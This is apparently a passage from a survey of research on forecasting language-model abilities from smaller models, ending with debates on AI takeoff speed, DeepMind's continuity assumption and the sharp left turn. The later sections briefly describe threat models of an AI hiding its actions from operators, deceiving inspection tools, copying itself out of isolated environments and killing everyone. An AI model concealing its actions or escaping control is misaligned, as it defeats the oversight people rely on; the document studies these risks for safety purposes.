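Researchers were already trying to predict larger models' scores from those of smaller models before the mirage paper appeared. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark scores to larger models in December 2020. In March 2023, a month before the mirage preprint, OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's task performance from far smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed its method and had conceded that it still could not predict some abilities. Some later work responds directly to the mirage paper, and some mentions it only in passing.

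### From scale to loss to score

The common method has two steps. A developer trains several small models, fits a scaling law to their loss and extends it to the planned size. The developer then fits a second curve, which converts loss into a task score, and applies it to the forecast loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical form of the second curve:

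y = a · e^(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x measures how badly the model predicts a held-out body of text, and a, b and c are constants that the developer fits to the small models.

Loss serves as the middle step because scores often vary noisily with parameter count or computation. Models with the same loss tend to get similar scores whatever their size, as in Du's experiments, so partly trained copies of a model can supply extra points for the second curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a variant that uses the loss on the task's correct answers instead of the loss on general text. Its small models together take about 1% of the computation the large one will need.

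When developers predict a task score from a forecast of the model's loss, a small error in the loss can lead to a large error in the score. Suppose a model scores 27% on a task at a loss of 2.05 and 50% at a loss of 2.00. A developer who forecasts a loss of 2.05 for a model that ends up at 2.00 would be off by 2.5% in the loss and 23 percentage points in the score.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied the first step with models of 4 million to 268 million parameters. Earlier surveys had found scaling laws unreliable when researchers fitted them to models below about 100 million parameters. The 2026 paper attributes much of this to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are training settings such as how far the model's parameters move at each update. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, no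 scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate enough to forecast results for models about eight times larger than the largest in the fit.

Longer forecasts were much less reliable. The team fitted several laws to separate samples of training runs, all with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws gave similar predictions near those sizes but diverged for larger models, because they implied very different values for the floor L∞. Small models' losses are so far above the floor that they hardly constrain its value.

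The second step in the 2026 paper also assumes that models with equal loss have equal abilities. Earlier research supports this across changes in size, settings and design, but only when the training data stay the same. A developer can meet that condition when comparing two model designs on the same text, but not when changing the text between generations of models. In that case, an old curve relating loss to score may predict the wrong score even if the loss forecast is perfect.

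### Why wrong answers matter

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the problem of forecasting a year after the mirage paper, with several new co-authors. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which a predictable quantity turns into an unpredictable one. They studied multiple-choice tests, where a program calculates the score from the model's probabilities in four stages:

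1. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything the model could write next. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. It converts the logarithm back into a probability.
3. It discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It turns these shares into accuracy (1 if the correct option has the largest share, otherwise 0) or a Brier score.

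The third stage brings in the wrong options for the first time:

share of correct option = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong₁) + p(wrong₂) + p(wrong₃)]

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Three models of increasing size might give these probabilities:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
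| Sydney | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.81 | 1.71 |
| Canberra's share of the four options | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer, Canberra, triples from each model to the next, and the loss falls by 1.1 each time. But the medium model gets the question wrong because it picked up a strong association between Australia and Sydney before learning which city is the capital. Even with a perfect forecast for Canberra, a forecaster would also need one for Sydney to predict accuracy.

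The Brier score does not help here because it also gets worse and then better. Canberra's share guarantees a correct answer only if it is above one half. With a share of 0.4, the model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each and wrong if one of them has 0.6.

To see how common this problem is, the team tested five families of openly available models, ranging from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For most families, it also tested copies saved during training. The team then calculated the correlation between the score on each question and the amount of training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the team rescaled the probabilities over the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that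 high. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the relationship again.

The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The team ranked the quantities from most to least predictable for each combination of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, and the ranking matched the expected order in at least 82% of cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either option was close to overtaking the correct one, so a gain on one question need not offset a loss on another. The averages are probably still steadier than the individual questions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations among existing models and made no forecasts, so their study does not establish how large the error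 in a forecast of a benchmark's average would be.

In 2023, Schaeffer's team removed jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results by switching to the Brier score. The 2024 paper, which Schaeffer also led, says that this switch is not enough to make performance predictable, because the Brier score depends on the wrong answer options as much as accuracy does. The two results are compatible, since a curve without a jump can still be a poor guide to the next model's performance. But the 2023 advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting now needs a qualification.

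The paper proposes forecasting the probability a model will assign to every wrong option on every question. Its early results are somewhat encouraging because the probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases. One likely reason is that larger models get better at recognising what kind of answer a question calls for. However, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the paper leaves open whether such trends can be fitted well enough to extrapolate.

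### Counting rare successes

Hu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, called the "mirage" paper the closest work to their own but accepted only one of its two arguments, that small models' scores look like zero because tests are too coarse to measure them. They rejected the change of metric because a smooth substitute gives little information about the exact-match score that people care about.

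The 2023 reanalysis had dealt with this by adding questions. Hu's team instead had the model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeded, and called the method PassUntil. If a model needs K attempts to get r correct answers, its estimated success rate on that question is r/K. The team usually stopped after one or two successes and gave up after 100,000 attempts, so it could detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

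The team then derived a law for how such success rates should grow. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, as in the reanalysis. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, the product becomes

success rate = e^(−c · N^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α · log N

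With α at 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in size halves the negative logarithm of the success rate. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, models 10, 100 and 1,000 times its size would succeed 0.3%, 6% and 24% of the time. A test with one attempt at each of 100 questions would probably record zero for the two smallest models, so the third model's score would look like a jump. PassUntil can measure all four, which gives the forecaster two more points for fitting the line.

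To test the method, the team trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and other text. In each series, it used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The tasks were writing short programs (HumanEval), working out dates, and naming a film from a row of emoji, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability. The team made one forecast by fitting a single curve to each benchmark, and another by fitting a curve to every question and using the loss on the correct answers to help with the hardest questions.

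| Task and model series | Actual success rate (%) | Error with one curve per benchmark | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99 | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28 | +21% | +3% |
| Dates, series 2 | 0.35 | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji films, series 2 | 0.26 | −9% | +19% |

The errors are relative to the actual rate. The paper's abstract gives only the smallest of the eight errors, 0.05%. The others are still good for success rates that would barely be detectable on ordinary tests. However, the target model was only 1.6 times larger than the largest model in the fit, or about 2.6 times the computation under the team's training recipe. The experiment did not test whether the line stays straight up to a model ten or a hundred times larger.

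Other tasks did not follow the line. Hu's team tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate rose faster and faster relative to the law as models grew, a pattern the team called accelerated emergence and warned is hard to predict. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so points were missing from the curve. The evidence is thin, with only 20 questions per task, but the method was designed to remove the measurement problem that the reanalysis had identified.

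The paper proves that long chains of steps cannot explain this acceleration. If the success rate on each step follows the law, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole task, so growth slows relative to the law. The same task can still appear to jump on an ordinary chart of percentages, as in Barak's hurdle example. The team suggested instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a mechanism that improves faster with size takes over from a weaker one. Curves based on two mechanisms fitted the results well, but the team drew them after seeing the results. If this explanation is right, a forecast based on small models may describe a mechanism that the large model no longer uses.

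PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone produces successes, and it needs a quick way to check every answer. A program can check 100,000 short pieces of code, but expert judges could not read 100,000 plans for a biological attack like those RAND's volunteers wrote.

### Training small models on the task

Another way to get a signal from small models that are still guessing at a task is to fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples of that task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models start to beat guessing at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than models that only see a few examples in their prompt. More fine-tuning examples shift this starting point towards weaker models. The team proposed measuring how the starting point moves as the number of examples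 shrinks, then extending that trend to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They described a task score with a bent line:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss on its original training text, B is the score from guessing, and A is the slope after the bend. The score stays at B until the loss falls to E, and then it rises. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

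E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The team fitted all the constants at once to the scores of many fine-tuned models. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt then gives the loss at which an ordinary model should start to succeed.

Snell's group ran its main test on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. It fitted the curve only to copies of the smallest model and checked the forecast against the larger two. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K (math word problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). On all four, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold.

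The method could predict further ahead on some tasks than on others. The team removed the better-trained copies step by step and checked when the forecasts failed. On MMLU, the method could predict the threshold from models trained with less than a quarter of the computation of the first model to pass it (a factor of 4.3). The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. These are the best cases, and on GSM8K one forecast between two successful ones failed.

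A margin of 0.1 in the loss also corresponds to a large difference in model size. In a second experiment, Snell's team applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The team forecast a threshold about 0.15 below that model's loss, which it converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. If lowering the loss by 0.15 takes more than four times the parameters, an error of 0.1 would change the estimated parameter count by a factor of two or three. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta did not train a Llama 2 model of that size.

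Snell and colleagues took the problem from Wei's work on emergence and disputed part of the reanalysis. They found that scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stayed flat and then rose even when they measured the probability of the correct answer, much as Du and colleagues had found with their loss thresholds. They added that many metrics that matter for policy are all-or-nothing anyway. They accepted the transition as real and tried to forecast where it would occur.

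To use this method for a dangerous ability, the developer has to collect examples of the task, often several hundred, and train models to perform it. Fine-tuning may be less effective when a task combines many different skills, as the team acknowledged about AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions with software tools. Many of the abilities that worry safety researchers require a model to act as an agent.

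### Pooling results from many developers

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models, and developers rarely release more than five sizes of the same design. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore used 77 existing open models from 21 families, combining their scores on common benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

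Models from different families are hard to compare by training computation, because some developers get much more ability from the same amount of it. Ruan's team instead compared models using their benchmark scores. It applied principal component analysis, which reduces a large table of numbers to a few weighted averages that preserve most of the differences. The first average, which the team interpreted as general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. The first three together accounted for about 97%, with the second reflecting mathematics and coding and the third mainly programming. Within a family, the general ability measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation.

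The score on a new task is then an S-shaped function of these measures:

score ≈ h · σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three ability measures, the β's and α are constants fitted to the task, h is the highest possible score (close to 1), and σ is the standard S-curve that runs from 0 to 1.

The team fitted these curves to the 47 models that used no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested the forecasts on the 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four from Wei's catalogue of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models on the chart, performance followed a smooth but steep S-curve. The team could often locate the steep part from models that scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts based on computation alone were much worse. For the two arithmetic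 tasks, the team had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of the usual computation because too many of the weaker models already did them well.

Unlike most work on emergence, this study forecast the performance of models that did not yet exist. Ruan's team published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The team reported that its forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. This is better evidence than another smooth curve fitted to old results, because the team could not adjust the curves after seeing the new scores.

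However, placing a new model on the curve requires its scores on the common benchmarks, which are not available before training. A developer can get around this by testing smaller models from the same family and extrapolating the linear relationship between their ability measures and compute. That adds a step, and it fails if the larger model uses a new training recipe. The method therefore works best for estimating from cheap tests how a finished model will do on an expensive one.

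Ruan and his co-authors held out the top tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores on two agent benchmarks from their ordinary benchmark scores and the results of weaker models. The forecasts were accurate, and programming ability carried a large weight in them. But the test group contained so few models that the accuracy could be partly due to luck.

They also forecast how much step-by-step prompting would help strong models with GSM8K word problems, using only results from weaker models. This partly answers CSET's concern that new ways of using a model can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. Such a forecast covers only known techniques, because nobody can test a weak model with a method that hasn't been invented.

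Ruan and colleagues cite the mirage paper as one side of the debate over emergence, but it was more a good test case for their project than the reason for it. They began because training models for scaling studies is expensive, and they built on earlier attempts to extrapolate benchmark scores.

### How often a usable trend exists

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues examined how often forecasting works, which successful examples alone cannot show. They separately analyzed all 46 tasks, including well-known benchmarks, from a study that had reported reliable scaling on downstream tasks. Only 18, or 39%, improved along the smooth curve that the two-step method assumes. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

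Researchers comparing models trained on different data need to measure loss on a common text, and the choice of that text could also reverse a conclusion. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the team measured their loss on ordinary web pages. When the team used computer code instead, one collection appeared clearly better. On another benchmark, the same switch changed which collection seemed to be ahead. A forecaster has no obvious way to know which text to use.

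Results from one laboratory did not always carry over to another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one group's results but did not rise consistently in the other's. The second group offered fewer answer options, which could matter a good deal if Schaeffer's team is right about how wrong answer options affect scores. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared over the wider range in the other study.

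The BoolQ case suggests that the share of tasks that are predictable in principle may be higher than 39%. Some of the remaining 61% may have been too hard for the models in the original study, and better measurement may reveal a trend in others. The 2025 paper limits its claim to current practice, and mentions the reanalysis only to say that changing the metric removes emergence in some cases but not others. It advises developers to establish that a trend exists for their particular task and setup before relying on it.

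Other researchers have since tried to repair or replace the middle step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) drops loss and reports that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training computation, as long as the ratio of training text to parameters stays fixed. The PassUntil law has much the same form, but uses model size instead of computation. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for the amount of relevant material in the prompt, and reports good forecasts for two Llama 2 models.

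*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still predicts task scores from loss, but argues against averaging it. Two models with the same average loss can do well on different kinds of text, and a single S-curve cannot represent all the ways task scores change. The paper instead uses a small neural network to predict a range of likely future scores from the loss on individual tokens and the model's past scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* looks for measures that forecast accuracy better than loss does. One of its tests uses the first 80,000 steps of training to forecast accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much computation. Both methods can forecast the later stages of a run that has already begun. This could give a developer time to stop the run, but it does not help them decide whether to start it.

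By 2026 no single method had become standard, and how far ahead a forecast was reliable depended heavily on whether small models could already do some of the task. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered about a thousandfold increase in computation, but Snell's group pointed out that these were for tasks on which the smaller models had already begun to improve. For tasks on which models were still guessing, the same group's own forecasts covered about a fourfold increase at best. Dangerous abilities that small models lack completely are among these harder cases.

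### Forecasting agents by date

Outsiders usually do not know how much computation a company has used for its newest model, let alone the model's loss. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, therefore tried to forecast the best agents' benchmark scores from public information. In their preferred method, they used a straight line to predict an Elo rating from a release date, then an S-curve to predict a benchmark score from that rating. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. This is the same two-step method as before, but with release date instead of scale and Elo rating instead of loss.

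The team compared six versions on past data from 38 models, each time fitting the curves to older models and testing them on newer ones. For the leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points with date and Elo rating, 12.5 with date alone and 11.9 with computation alone. A general ability measure like Ruan's did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but some leading models lacked the necessary benchmark scores. Some test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

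In February 2025, the team published forecasts for three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing real software bugs, Cybench on cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench on machine learning research engineering, where human experts score 1. The high mark in the table is 90% on the first two benchmarks and expert level on RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best public agents, January 2026 | Expected date of the high mark | 95% interval |
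|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for the first two benchmarks are for the best public agents, while the RE-Bench date is for an agent that has had little work done to improve it. With the simple agent, the expected date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified is January 2028 instead of March 2026.

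That gap comes from elicitation, the work of getting the most out of a finished model through prompts, tools and extra attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the team's simple agent and 62% with the best public one. That 29-point difference is about three times the typical error in the tests on past data. Someone who correctly forecasts a model's underlying ability can still be far off about what its users will achieve. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they left out newer models trained to reason at length before answering.

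The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are difficult to judge against later scores because the benchmark turned out to be faulty. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, which is below the forecast of 87% for January 2026. The S-curve behind the forecast assumed that scores could reach 100%.

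The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. A score that matched the forecast could therefore reflect memorized solutions as well as better programming ability.

Pimpale's group mentions the reanalysis only in its survey of related work, and its forecasting method does not depend on the metric explanation. The method assumes that the best models will keep improving at the recent pace, however developers achieve this. A government could use it to estimate when agents will reach a certain score. But because the only input is a model's release date, it would not give a separate forecast to a developer about to train a model with ten times the usual computation.

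## Discontinuity restated: smooth relative to inputs, not to time

Pimpale's group forecast scores by date, while most earlier methods forecast them by scale. Progress can look smooth under one approach and abrupt under the other. If developers start adding computation much faster, scores may rise abruptly when plotted against time while still following their earlier trend when plotted against computation.

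Safety writers have used "discontinuity" to mean at least three things: a jump in the score on one task, such as GPT-3's on three-digit addition; a jump in general capability across many tasks after only a small increase in inputs (computation, data and research effort); and progress that is very fast in calendar time. The reanalysis examined jumps on single tasks, but arguments about AI safety mostly concern general capability and speed.

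### Fast progress without a jump

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on a broad test of ability whenever total inputs grow tenfold. Inputs grow tenfold a year for two years, so the score goes from 50 to 60 to 70. Then AI systems take over much of the research, inputs grow a thousandfold in the third year, and the score reaches 100. Progress that year is three times as fast as before, but each tenfold increase still adds 10 points. Someone who knew how much inputs would grow could have predicted the third-year score from the first two years. Progress would have been discontinuous relative to inputs if the score had gone from 70 to 100 on a single tenfold increase.

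Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider a runaway acceleration of this kind plausible. Their document is Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It borrows a growth model from economics:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips c, research effort equals c · A, and the equation becomes

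dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ exceeds β by 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Under the formula, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 41 months, though in reality some limit would stop them first. Up to that point, A never skips a value, and every increase in speed follows an increase in research effort.

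If β exceeds λ, the doublings take longer and longer instead. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for the ratio λ/β in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which points to a slowdown. The median estimates for several other fields, including computer vision, are above 1, but the differences are not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments, so it probably overstates growth. The evidence does not settle whether such a feedback loop would accelerate.

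A short timeline to AGI does not imply a discontinuous path afterwards either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies the distinction to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years. Such a forecast may be consistent with a gradual "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The survey also separates takeoff from diffusion, the speed at which the economy puts new abilities to use. A real jump in capability could therefore take years to appear in economic statistics, and modest improvements could transform an economy that adopted them quickly.

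### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

Safety researchers had argued about takeoff for years before the reanalysis. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, MIRI, wrote a running reply to the essay in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

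Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above the usual 3% or so. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. Because developers work hard to make AI useful, its usefulness should improve fairly steadily.

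Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that a slightly worse AI would precede a powerful one, but disagreed about whether its effects would be nearly as large. Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of humanity's impact. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas people would be trying to make AI useful. Yudkowsky thought this showed that the two cases differed, but was not a reason to expect a smooth curve for AI.

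Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. A small improvement in concealment could therefore produce a large change in behaviour. He expected the world economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, with no period of much faster growth first.

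The two also disagreed about how to interpret the history of AI. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had broken the trend in Go performance with very little new technology. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a later conversation in the series, Christiano said that Yudkowsky seemed to overestimate the size of that jump, and asked how he pictured a graph of chess programs' quality over time. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from very little play. He thought that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view for modern AI. Two weeks earlier, he had called another result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side.

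Neither position requires a jump in loss. Christiano's reasoning implies that loss should fall smoothly and that scores should rise fairly steadily on the tasks developers are trying to improve. His essay allowed for rapid change in features that nobody is optimising. GPT-3's arithmetic fits that exception because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text in general, so even a real jump there would have been little evidence against his theory. Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that loss and the error on each step of a task can both fall smoothly while some complete abilities arrive suddenly and their consequences more suddenly still. He granted that some part of such a process will always look smooth in hindsight.

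The smooth curves in the mirage paper therefore fit both views. They weakened one kind of evidence for Yudkowsky's side, the sharp rises on benchmark charts, and Barnett's LessWrong post treated them as evidence against discontinuous understanding. But the two men disagreed about whether an AI with 95% of an ability has anything like 95% of the effect, and counting wrong digits cannot settle that.

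### DeepMind's approximate continuity assumption

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that general AI capabilities will scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They don't assume the same about calendar time. They see a significant chance of a large jump in time if AI systems reach expert level at AI research, but research effort would have jumped as well, so capabilities could stay on their old trend relative to inputs. They add in a footnote that a drastic enough acceleration relative to inputs would count as a jump.

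This definition makes the assumption more believable but harder to check. Researchers can count computation in arithmetic operations, but they have no agreed way to measure the research effort of thousands of AI agents of varying quality. If they estimated that effort from the progress the agents made, no result could contradict the assumption.

The plan allows for some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A surprise is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Shah and colleagues chose reliability as the threshold because the harms they worry about most require an AI to carry out complex plans. That threshold seems right for a plan with one chance of success, but less so for misuse that an attacker can keep retrying. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one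 of ten succeeds is 97%.

The plan supports the assumption with four claims, beginning with the history of technology. When many people work on a problem, they divide it into parts. A breakthrough on one part does little for the whole if the other parts hold it back, and if the parts can substitute for one another, their ups and downs tend to average out. Katja Grace and others searched for historical exceptions and found several technologies that made more than a century's worth of progress at once on some measure. The plan treats such events as rare because the search was extensive and found few cases. It acknowledges that a new training technique could be a discontinuous improvement on the old one, but considers this unlikely.

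The second claim is that broad measures of ability have not shown large, sudden jumps. One cited study, by Owen, extrapolated aggregate benchmark scores over a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. On a four-option test, where guessing yields 25%, a 20-point error is more than a quarter of the range between guessing and a perfect score. Another study was much more accurate, predicting the average error rate over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computation. The plan also cites Ruan's general ability measure, which rose smoothly over five orders of magnitude of computation.

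Shah and colleagues cite the reanalysis for their third claim, which is that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may be better explained by measurement artefacts. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points, and their literature search found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90%. They describe two, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Both jumps involved roughly a tenfold or greater increase in computation, so a model of intermediate size might have shown a gentler rise. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose by 72 points between its two largest models, well over 50, but reached only 80%.

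They summarize the mirage paper as showing that the dramatic cases can "mostly be explained" by the choice of metric, which is closer to the wording of the preprint than to the softened conclusion of the final version. They also cite the 2024 follow-up on wrong answer options. But they write that even if other metrics could have predicted the known jumps, it is "not clear that this supports the approximate continuity assumption". They give much the same reasons as Wei and CSET: users need a completed task, which the smoother metric may not predict, and researchers found the smoother metrics only in hindsight.

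DeepMind's plan credits the reanalysis but relies on it only a little. Most of the support for the assumption comes from the history of technology and the broad benchmarks.

The fourth claim is that no specific mechanism for a future jump looks likely. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing candidate, such as a level of coherence in reasoning that unlocks many abilities together. Step-by-step prompting, for example, starts to help only in models above a certain size. They reply that this size is just where one way of prompting overtakes another, and that average performance with step-by-step prompting improves smoothly with scale. They also argue that other technologies have thresholds too, yet rarely progress discontinuously. Expecting the same of AI is a reasonable default, but it assumes that AI resembles those technologies, which Yudkowsky would deny.

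### What the plan loses if the assumption is false

Approximate continuity lets DeepMind learn from experience. If the next model is only somewhat more capable than the current one, engineers can test a safety method now, find out where it fails and fix it before the stakes rise much further. They can also prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave preparing for more powerful systems until later. For instance, they can improve their detection of misuse as models get better at hacking, and strengthen the isolated environments that models run in before a model can copy itself out.

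Without continuity, a method that worked on every previous model might fail on the next one with no partial failure first. Engineers would have built the existing monitoring and access controls for a weaker system. DeepMind would have to prepare for each new model to have abilities far beyond any the company had seen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins, and that at the extreme no company could afford adequate protection.

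Even a smooth curve can surprise a developer that trains a model with ten times the computation of its last one and tests nothing in between. The plan cites an estimate that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase normally takes around 20 months, and Shah and colleagues describe larger increases between models as rare.

Nor does continuity make a system safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

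G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap G between capability and control grows whenever capability improves faster, however smoothly both improve. A growing gap can still be small, and its growth alone does not show that anyone will lose control. A system can also be badly controlled when its capabilities are not accelerating.

### The sharp left turn since 2023

Krakovna, a contributor to DeepMind's plan, later reviewed her group's 2022 post on the sharp left turn. She still endorsed its breakdown of the scenario into separate claims, and added that the scenario is a special case of a broader "consensus" account of how misaligned AI could lead to disaster. That account requires capabilities to generalise far and people to fail to intervene, but does not require capabilities to generalise all at once or discontinuously.

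It also doesn't require alignment techniques to stop working altogether. She thinks it probably relies on a weaker version of that claim, such as that tools for inspecting a model's reasoning fail to detect deception. She gave no sign that the reanalysis had prompted any of this, and her group had already marked discontinuity as optional before the reanalysis came out.

Other accounts also leave out suddenness. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that systems would start to work well far outside the domains they were trained in. LessWrong's reference entry, *Sharp Left Turn*, does not specify how fast capabilities generalise.

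Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, gives the fullest recent defence in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics because they generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on those. He thinks an AI that could do all three in any field would go far beyond existing human knowledge, as humanity has gone far beyond what it knew in ancient Egypt.

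In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models lacked the full combination. A model could notice a mistake while answering, but it did not permanently correct what it knew the way a person or a scientific community can.

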